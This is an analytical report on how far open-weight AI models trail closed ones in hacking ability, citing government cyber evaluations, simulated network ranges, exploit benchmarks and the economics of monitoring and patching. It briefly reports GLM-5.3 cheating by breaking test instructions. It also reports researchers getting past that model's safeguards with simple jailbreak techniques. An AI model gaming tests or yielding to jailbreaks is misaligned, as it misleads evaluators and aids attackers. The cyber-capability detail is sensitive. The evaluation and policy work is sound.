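General indexes mix hacking with mathematics, science questions and ordinary programming. AISI assessed hacking separately in July 2026, using two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws, reverse-engineering compiled programs, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. Eighteen were pitched at someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 at someone with one to three years in the field, 19 at someone with three to ten years, and eight at experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task.

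On these tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. This held at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI gave the models 20 times as much text to work with and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

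AISI's second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when new.

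AISI combined the results of its narrow tasks and network tests to estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months. Its earlier internal tests, on open-weight models released between January and September 2025, had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag is probably shrinking, but AISI trusts the network results less than the narrow-task results because it has fewer networks to test on. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. If the model lost track of the plan, an attacker could help by taking over the planning.

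The open-weight models were also much cheaper. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Pair | Closed model, per task | Open-weight model, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models outside the developers' own services, so its costs may have differed, and so would an attacker's. AISI's comparison gives every model the same number of attempts, even though one Opus run costs as much as about 70 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro.

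Like AISI, CAISI placed GLM-5.2's hacking skills level with those of Opus 4.6. It placed the model's overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. But that lag is a poor measure of how far GLM-5.2 trails the current best model. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's engine for running web code into working attacks. GLM-5.2 achieved 21% of the benchmark's goals, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, which had been public since April.

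The results were out of date within weeks. Moonshot put its next model, Kimi K3, online in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 came out one month after GLM-5.2 and closed about a third of GLM-5.2's gap to the best American models.

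Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten runs. The two most reliable public closed models did so six and seven times out of ten. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten and the runs are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, about the same as one try with the best closed model. But one success is weak evidence for that rate. A real company might also notice the failed attempts, whereas the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

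Judging by ExploitBench, more attempts would not have helped with exploit development. The benchmark's most serious goal is to run the attacker's own code on the target. The best closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, because it did better on the easier stages of an attack, but it still could not complete one.

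Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained it specifically for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it first among open-weight models on a version of ECI for hacking, level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

That is at the upper end of AISI's range, but it doesn't show that open-weight models fell further behind after July. Mantell and Stewart summarised the result in late October and referred to closed models from six to seven months ago. If Epoch counted back from October, the lag when GLM-5.3's weights came out was a month or two shorter, about the same as AISI's estimate.

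### Home computers and models that nobody can buy

The measurements so far compare the best public closed model with the best open-weight one. A user limited to a home computer is further behind, because home computers can't run the largest open-weight models.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Epoch AI's data from May 2026 allow a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, is the hosted version of an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. Compressed to four bits per parameter, the open-weight model takes up about 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card. Epoch AI scored the hosted version at 144.9, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed by April 2025. The lag is therefore at least ten months, and probably somewhat longer for the compressed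 model, since compression usually reduces accuracy slightly.

The home user was even worse off in points. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month, scored 156.6, almost 12 points more than the home user's model. Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model from January, was about 8 points behind Gemini, so having to run a model at home widened the gap by roughly half.

It is unclear how many people face this larger gap, since a user can also rent a machine or find a lax host. The home-computer lag applies mainly to people who trust nobody else with their requests or can't pay anonymously.

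A different gap separates the models that the public can use from those that companies keep to themselves or share with selected partners. Claude Mythos Preview was restricted in this way when CAISI tested it. On ExploitBench, it captured 57% of the goals, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, the best public model, and 21% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was nearly as large as GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2. However, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on CAISI's set of hacking puzzles.

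None of the published lags include models that stay inside a company. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier in private, and Epoch AI lists unreleased models as one reason its estimate may be too low. But public models are the right comparison for the value of monitoring, because a fraudster banned from ChatGPT loses access to GPT-5.5 and never had access to Mythos Preview. The extra gap to a restricted model reflects the effect of withholding that model, which is a different policy from monitoring.

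### How far can these numbers be trusted?

GLM-5.2 has probably been through more of these comparisons than any other open-weight model, and the answers range from two months to seven.

| Basis of comparison | Closed model at about the same level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
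| AISI's narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI's hacking tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's overall score | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

Some of this spread reflects real differences between skills. A model can be close behind on short puzzles and far behind on long plans. Outside hacking, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on a test of whether models can follow photographs of furniture assembly. But Z.ai's claim and CAISI's results disagree even about programming, and the choice of test seems to be the main reason.

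Developers can train models for public benchmarks, whether or not the training improves them at anything else. On CAISI's private programming test, in which a model rewrites a tool in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing real bugs, they scored 75% and 81%. The gap may also be wider on the private test because that test is harder, since hard tests separate models more clearly than tests on which they all do well. Nearly every score on CAISI's mathematics tests, for instance, was above 95%, so those tests could show little difference between models.

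*How far behind are open models?*, a blog post from May 2026, found that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones. The sample is small and the author made some judgement calls, but Epoch AI also believes that open-weight models do relatively worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. The lag may therefore be several months longer than public benchmarks indicate on tasks that no developer has trained for, which would include much of what an attacker does.

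A model can also get the right answer by breaking a test's rules. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 and saw it succeed at multi-stage attacks, but the model also broke the instructions of some tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). An attacker won't mind a model that breaks rules, but a score that comes from exploiting a flaw in the test is weak evidence that the model could do the same to a real target.

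The way testers set up a model can also make open-weight models look weaker than they are. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. AISI did no such tuning for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Attackers have time to experiment with prompts and to fine-tune an open-weight model, so they may well get more out of it than a government tester does in a few weeks.

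CAISI also switched off the filters around the closed models before testing them. This makes them look stronger than the versions on sale, but it matches the choice model's definition of s_H as the chance of success if nobody interferes. All the models kept their refusal training. That probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's hacking scores, because it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals.

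GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in its joint assessment with AISI later the same month. Small differences in set-up may explain the change. Three percentage points matter little in a test score, but they can have a larger effect on the estimated lag. Companies release new closed models every few weeks, so a difference of a few points can change which closed model an open-weight model is judged to match, and with it the lag by a month or more.

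Sudden jumps by closed models cause a deeper problem, because a lag can be measured only once open-weight models have caught up. OpenAI's o1 models of late 2024 were such a jump. By Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1 caught up 130 days after the release of o1-preview. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 blog post, found that on its author's own tasks, no open-weight model, including DeepSeek-R1, had caught up with o1 eleven months after that release.

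Some analysts think no fixed set of tests can cover the whole period since 2022. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* splits that period into eras and judges each era's models on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. This avoids comparing today's models on tests they all pass, but the result depends on which benchmarks the analysts consider important.

The most recent large jump in hacking ability came in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned in July that its estimated lag of 4 to 7 months could not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump, since the open-weight models it had tested were only level with closed models from before it. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) soon gave a partial answer, finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, the ability for which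 Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI had also rated GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about four months after Mythos Preview, and only a month after Kimi K3 failed to complete any exploits of the most serious kind.

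## Which harms depend on having the strongest model?

A four-month lag makes almost no difference to someone writing phishing emails, but it can determine whether an attacker gets into a well-defended company at all. For the same lag, the gap in success rates, s_H − s_U, varies by task. It depends largely on how many things have to go right and whether the user can easily try again.

### The same improvement in three kinds of task

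In this invented example, every job an attacker wants done is a chain of small operations. A weak model gets 10% of operations wrong, a better one 5%, and the best one 2.5%.

Writing a phishing letter takes one operation, and the user can read the result and ask again if it is bad. With one retry, the weak model produces a usable letter 99% of the time and the better one 99.75%. A harm like this is saturated, meaning extra capability adds almost nothing because weak models already do nearly everything the user wants. Routine scripts probably belong in this category too.

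Suppose breaking into a poorly protected company takes five operations, all of which have to succeed. An attacker who goes after 100 such companies gets into 59 on average with the weak model and 77 with the better one. This kind of harm rises steadily with capability. A better model may also work faster and need less supervision, so the attacker can try more companies in the same time.

An attack on a well-defended network might take 60 operations in a row. The weak model completes the whole attack 0.2% of the time, the better one about 5%, and the best one 22%. This is a threshold harm, meaning that better models make little visible difference for a long time, and then a few more improvements make a previously hopeless attack realistic.

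| Task | 10% errors | 5% errors | 2.5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, with one retry | 99% | 99.75% | 99.94% |
| Five operations in a row | 59% | 77% | 88% |
| Sixty operations in a row | 0.2% | 5% | 22% |

New software flaws have a threshold for a different reason. An attacker who finds one flaw can use it against anyone who runs the program and hasn't installed a fix. If 1,000 companies run the program and a model has a 1% chance of finding a usable flaw, the attacker can expect to expose 10 companies on average. A 20% chance raises that average to 200.

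Real attacks don't follow this example exactly, because models notice and fix some of their mistakes, but tests of GLM-5.2 roughly match its prediction. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks, then stalled partway through the simulated network. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar split. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 showed about the same technical depth as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the multi-stage attack scenarios, it often got through the reconnaissance or an early break-in but completed none of them, and the three closed models did better. Irregular attributes the gap to sustained execution over long chains rather than the sophistication of the techniques.

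A task that needs the strongest model this year may need only an ordinary one next year. If the error rate per operation fell to 0.1%, the 60-operation attack would succeed 94% of the time, and further improvements would add little, as is already true of phishing letters.

### Has ordinary hacking already become saturated?

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on security policy, starts from an independent evaluation of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. The evaluators found the model competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks, but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Both closed models were only one to two months older.

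Uren also describes a hacker of limited skill who used the same two closed models to break into at least 14 companies. By June those models were no longer the best available, and Uren argues that the hacker could easily get the same automation by running Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, locally. "Straightforward, workaday hacking does not require frontier models anymore," he writes. He concludes from this that dangerous models can't be kept away from criminals, and that governments should put their effort into securing networks.

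The central step in the argument is Uren's judgement, since nobody reran the hacker's attacks with Qwen 3.6. That judgement may have been slightly early for a model that fits on a home computer, because Opus 4.5 was seven months old when Uren wrote and home-computer models trailed by at least ten months on Epoch AI's general index. Someone who could rent a large machine had a better substitute, GLM-5.2, which AISI found did at least as well as Opus 4.5 on both kinds of hacking test. By December 2026, Opus 4.5 is more than a year old, so the objection about timing mostly no longer applies.

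Defenders' observations also fit Uren's account. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in November of the rise in AI-assisted attacks that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". AI had made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent at things they could already do.

A better model does, however, improve speed and persistence. Uren shows that a criminal doesn't need the strongest model to break into companies, but not that the strongest model would add nothing. In the invented example, the attacker breaks into 59 companies with the weak model and would break into 18 more with the better one. Ordinary hacking therefore looks partly saturated, in that the individual techniques are available to everyone but the number of victims probably still rises with capability.

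Uren also concedes that attackers can't just tell an open-weight model to run a whole campaign by itself. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview over this kind of task, so his evidence doesn't make the debate about Mythos moot. To make it moot, he would have to show that open-weight models can carry out the hardest attacks too.

### What the strongest models added in late 2026

The hardest test so far is Zero Energy, one of AISI's simulated networks, or cyber ranges. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the range where GLM-5.2 stalled, it has no planted route in, and its security controls are stronger.

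Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network on all 12 runs, at a median cost of about $168. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, for $429, and an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never broke in, though AISI thinks more time or different prompting might have helped it. The two successful models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen any model do this in its ranges before.

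The jump from no successes to all successes within a few months looks like a threshold. But the results don't measure how often the models would succeed against real companies, because Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching, and it is smaller than most corporate networks. AISI had also misconfigured it, so the models started with more internal access than intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. That mistake probably doesn't explain the jump, because GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have had the same advantage and still failed.

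On 1 December, the day AISI published the result, the NCSC warned all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, and told IT teams to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. A week earlier, the NCSC had described attackers using familiar weaknesses. Both can be true, because the November warning covered what criminals were doing, while the December one covered what the best models could do with their safeguards off.

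Other tests of the same two model generations show a large but less abrupt improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on CyScenarioBench, its set of multi-stage attacks, and on FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
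| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the difficulty labels are rough. The average may rise gradually because each challenge has its own threshold and the thresholds are spread out, even though a model goes from failing to solving each challenge quite suddenly. An attacker usually cares about one target, and the average can hide a sudden change from failure to success on that target. The elite challenges suggest that there is at least one more threshold that models have not yet reached.

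A company can also cross a capability threshold without releasing a new model. Earlier in 2026, AISI tested an updated version of Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a range that no model had completed. The updated version completed it in three of ten attempts.

### Does any open-weight model come near?

A month before GLM-5.3 was announced, Kimi K3 had scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build exploits, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

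GLM-5.3 is also smaller, with 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, compared with about 750 billion for GLM-5.2. At the same precision, its weights take up less than half the memory. So within two months, the best open-weight model for hacking had become both more dangerous and easier to host. It is still far too big for a home computer, but more people can afford to rent a machine that can run it.

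GLM-5.3's safeguards do little to make misuse harder. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques that never worked on Claude models with safeguards. These success rates matter mainly for people with little skill who use the model through a host, since a skilled user running it locally can remove the refusals altogether.

The evidence suggests that long attacks do depend on having the strongest model. GLM-5.2 completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multi-stage attacks in Irregular's later tests, but it broke the rules of some tests. AISI has published no result for any open-weight model on Zero Energy. GLM-5.3 would probably fail there, because it ranked level with closed models from early 2026, and even GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, made no progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro's result is harder to predict.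 It matched a closed model from September on general tests, but those are a poor guide to whether it can sustain a long intrusion.

For now, a local model may be good enough for an attacker who wants a working exploit for a known flaw, but probably not for one who wants to get into a hardened network without help. The second attacker also can't simply sign up for GPT-6.2 Astra and get what AISI got. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched the public version with tighter safeguards and keeps a more permissive one for approved security users. If those safeguards drive the attacker to an open-weight model that almost never succeeds, they still prevent nearly all of the harm.

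### Is biology different?

Developing a biological weapon would also require a long series of steps to go right, many of them in a laboratory, where a model can advise but can't do the work. Help with most of the steps may be useless if the user fails at one of the others. This suggests that a model has to reach some threshold of capability before it makes much difference. Researchers can't test this directly, so they ask models questions that usually only experienced biologists can answer.

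Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user with plenty of resources could make it. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology by giving it a web browser and rewarding it for success on relevant tasks. They separately trained it on hacking puzzles. They then compared the results with closed models and other open-weight ones.

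*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarises the biology scores. On a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the practical know-how that textbooks tend to leave out, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, both already public, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of how human experts would score. The study concluded that publishing the weights could add new biological capabilities, but OpenAI judged the addition marginal and published them.

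The 1.2-point gap could mean that open-weight models had nearly caught up in biology by mid-2025, or that the test may no longer distinguish well between leading models, since they all score close to the experts. Two models with nearly the same score could still differ a good deal in how much they help someone with lab work. The comparison with already public models is more informative. It suggests that withholding gpt-oss-120b would have prevented little, whatever the test measures, because a malicious user had substitutes of about the same quality.

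Developers have since become less sure that their models fall below the danger threshold. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. This is much weaker than showing that the model does help, but it means that the company's tests were no longer conclusive and that open-weight models would soon raise the same doubt.

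SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on dual-use biology, which has both medical and weapons uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields and refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it, so the hacking comparison with that model is incomplete. A user who couldn't get around those refusals would have received more help with hacking from GLM-5.2, the weaker model.

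So the measured gap in biology looks no larger than the gap in hacking, and possibly smaller. Nobody has measured whether it affects a real attempt. If no current model gets a novice over the threshold, s_H and s_U are both close to zero and monitoring prevents little today. If the best closed models do and open-weight models don't, monitoring the closed models may be the most valuable thing a provider does.

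### When a rare attempt outweighs thousands of common ones

Even a small chance of a highly damaging attack matters because the stakes are so high. In a hypothetical year, 100,000 people want phishing letters and two want help with an attack that would do $1 billion of damage. All of them know about the monitoring and move to an unmonitored model. Each successful letter does $500 of harm, and switching models lowers the success rate from 99.75% to 99%, as in the earlier example. Monitoring then prevents 100,000 × 0.0075 × $500, or $375,000, of harm from phishing.

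Suppose each of the two serious attackers would have a 1% chance of success with the monitored model but has only a 0.2% chance with an unmonitored one. Monitoring then prevents 2 × 0.008 × $1 billion, or $16 million, in expected harm. About 98% of its value comes from its effect on these two attackers, whom the provider never sees.

The $16 million result depends on its inputs. It would shrink to $2 million if the unmonitored model improved enough to give the attackers a 0.9% chance of success. Experience can't settle the inputs either. With these numbers, the chance of ten years passing without a successful attack is 82% if nobody monitors and 96% if the provider does, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence about whether the monitoring had worked.

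The value of monitoring also depends on who the attacker is. Anthropic's doubt about Opus 4.6 concerned state programmes, which can hire scientists and run the largest open-weight models on their own machines. Denying them access to a hosted model may hinder them little. It would hinder an untrained person with bad intentions much more, because that person would need the model to supply the skill. The case for monitoring rare, severe misuse is therefore strongest if a model can give such a person enough skill to cause severe harm, and it is still unknown whether a model can do so in biology.

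## What is a delay of a few months worth?

The examples so far compared two models on a single day. Over time, a company that monitors its best model can only delay attackers' access to a dangerous new ability, because an open-weight model with the same ability usually follows within months. Defenders can use those months to prepare.

### How a new ability spreads

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before the same hacking ability becomes available without safeguards. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls a similar window the "adaptation buffer". This window can open earlier, because it starts once people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, which may be before any model can do it. Toner therefore sees two ways to lengthen the buffer: delaying when the ability becomes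 widely available, and forecasting it sooner.

Toner offers this as an alternative to keeping dangerous AI away from bad actors indefinitely, which she thinks would fail and require ever more intrusive controls. Training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A rule about the most advanced models can therefore focus on a few companies, while a rule about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, has to cover more people each year.

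Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The access effect is that the same performance costs less over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model. The biggest spenders therefore reach a dangerous ability first, followed by smaller companies and eventually individuals. By then the biggest spenders usually have stronger models. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious actors the critical period.

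Pilz and colleagues assume in their basic model that people can use only the AI systems they train themselves, but recognise that this assumption fails when weights are published, because one rich developer can then give everyone a capability at once. An individual attacker only has to wait until somebody else trains a model like GLM-5.3 and publishes its weights, not until they can afford to train one themselves.

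### Putting a value on the head start

Suppose attackers get a new ability L months after defenders do. The value of the delay is

V = A + (B₀ − B_L)

A is the harm attackers would have done in those L months if they had gained the ability at the start. B₀ is the harm they would have done after those months in that case, and B_L is the harm they do after those months when they start late. B₀ − B_L is the later harm avoided because defences improved in the meantime.

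In an invented example, 10,000 systems have flaws that attackers can exploit only with the new ability. Attackers with that ability do $1,000 of harm a month to each exposed system, and owners patch 10% of the systems still exposed each month. Without a lag, attackers do $10 million of harm in the first month, $9 million in the second, and $100 million in total. A four-month lag, the low end of AISI's latest estimate for hacking, avoids $34.4 million of that. A ten-month lag, the high end of its 2025 range, avoids $65.1 million. The last six months of the longer lag avoid less harm than the first four because owners have patched about a third of the systems by then.

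B₀ and B_L are equal here, since owners patch at the same pace whether or not anyone is attacking. If owners do nothing until the attacks begin, the delay is worth nothing, because attackers do the same $100 million of harm a few months later. If the delay helps owners patch faster, it is worth more. The table's last two rows assume they patch 15% a month until the lag ends and 10% afterwards.

| Patching during the lag | Lag | Harm avoided during the lag | Later harm avoided | Value of the delay |
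|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | $34.4m | −$34.4m | $0 |
| None | 10 months | $65.1m | −$65.1m | $0 |
| 10% a month | 4 months | $34.4m | $0 | $34.4m |
| 10% a month | 10 months | $65.1m | $0 | $65.1m |
| 15% a month | 4 months | $34.4m | $13.4m | $47.8m |
| 15% a month | 10 months | $65.1m | $15.2m | $80.3m |

Faster patching can make up for a shorter lag, but it has to be much faster. To get as much benefit from a four-month lag as from a ten-month lag at the old pace, owners would have to patch about 23% of exposed systems a month.

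Measures other than patching can lower B_L. Toner also suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how to recover from a major attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "adaptation" for anything that reduces the expected harm from an AI ability once it has spread to a given extent.

Real owners also don't patch at a constant rate. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses over a billion patching records from the security company Qualys, covering flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists because attackers are known to use them. In 2025, 35% of affected installations were still open four weeks after the listing, up from 27% the year before, and about 9% had no prospect of being fixed soon. So owners fix most installations quickly and then almost stop. In the example, 9% would be 900 systems, on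 which attackers would do $900,000 of harm a month however long the lag had been.

Owners were also falling behind before the recent surge in AI-assisted flaw hunting. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), organisations fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38%, and the median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. Those flaws were already known, whereas defenders with early access to a new model have to find the flaws, confirm them and write the fixes.

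### What did defenders fix after April 2026?

The best evidence on how defenders use a head start comes from Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. These were the project's launch partners and, according to Anthropic, over 40 other organisations. In late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that malicious actors now had similarly capable models, citing GLM-5.3. The head start had lasted about five months.

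Anthropic wrote in May that it was withholding the model because no company yet had safeguards strong enough for a public release. The months after April therefore show what defenders can do when attackers have almost no access to the closed model. Monitoring a public model will usually give defenders less time than withholding it.

Companies that could fix their own code moved quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. In all of April it fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to the model and partly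 to better techniques for steering models and filtering their output.

By late May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported about 530 serious flaws, but the maintainers, who are often volunteers, had patched only 75. Many of the rest were still within the usual 90 days for a fix, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

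In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) went through Anthropic's public records again after nearly five months, around the time GLM-5.3's weights came out. Anthropic counted 26,153 findings and had reported fewer than 10% of them to maintainers. Its ledger showed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard showed 421, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two. On either figure, fewer than 2% of the findings had led to a fix by the time the head start ended.

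That percentage probably understates what the effort achieved. Many findings are minor, some will turn out to be wrong, and the ledger doesn't seem to include fixes partners made to their own products. Still, Anthropic says that people can't check and patch flaws as fast as the model finds them. More months and more people to write fixes would both have helped.

The security writer Bruce Schneier raises a different objection in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could already have been finding the same flaws with public models, and the restriction delayed them less than it seemed to. Anthropic concedes that public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they can't find the most sophisticated ones and are less effective than Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws. CAISI's tests support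 the claim about exploits, so the restriction probably delayed attackers more in building exploits than in finding flaws.

Defenders also still had flaws to fix. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the head of Britain's NCSC as saying that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in October. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that a newer closed model had found another 81 in Firefox, which had already been through the April clean-up. If stronger models keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed, each new model will open another window for defenders. If the models arrive quickly, those windows will overlap, and the same overworked people will have to handle them all.

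### When a fix points to the flaw

Attackers have always been able to learn where a flaw was from its published fix, but turning that into an exploit used to take a while. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 published flaws took a month or more to exploit. In the paper's own tests at Anthropic, Mythos Preview turned a published Firefox fix into a working exploit for part of the browser in less than an hour. Mozilla shipped that fix to users 18 days after publishing it.

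By October, an open-weight model could do something similar. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each and in less than two days. A user of one of those releases could have had files stolen just by visiting a malicious web page.

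The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 in total on Firefox and about the same on Chrome, where it didn't succeed. Mozilla has since fixed a second flaw that the latest attacks also relied on, so they should be harder to repeat. But none of the providers that served GLM-5.3 to the researchers, including Z.ai, blocked or refused a request.

Firefox is an easy case for defenders, because it downloads updates automatically and Mozilla now ships them weekly. If an attacker needs two days and every fix goes into the next weekly release, users are exposed for at most five days plus the time they take to restart the browser. Most software is updated more slowly. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's update service for companies typically takes a week to offer a patch to 90% of devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. An organisation that takes the median 43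 days to fix a flaw gives an attacker about six weeks to exploit it.

Schneier judged in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (April 2026) that the technology favours defenders as long as they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Epoch AI's experiment suggests that "quickly" now means within days. A head start is therefore better measured by how many users have installed a fix when the lag ends than by the number of flaws found or fixed, which can make defenders look safer than they are. A fix that users haven't installed by then may leave them worse off than a flaw nobody had noticed. If a head start produces many such fixes, B_L can exceed B₀.

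The Glasswing backlog has this problem because maintainers will publish most of those fixes after GLM-5.3's release, when attackers can easily turn them into exploits. Leaving the flaws unfixed would not be safer for long, because attackers can look for them too. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and then ship them faster. This is harder for open-source projects because their code is public.

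### Attackers who start early and attackers who can wait

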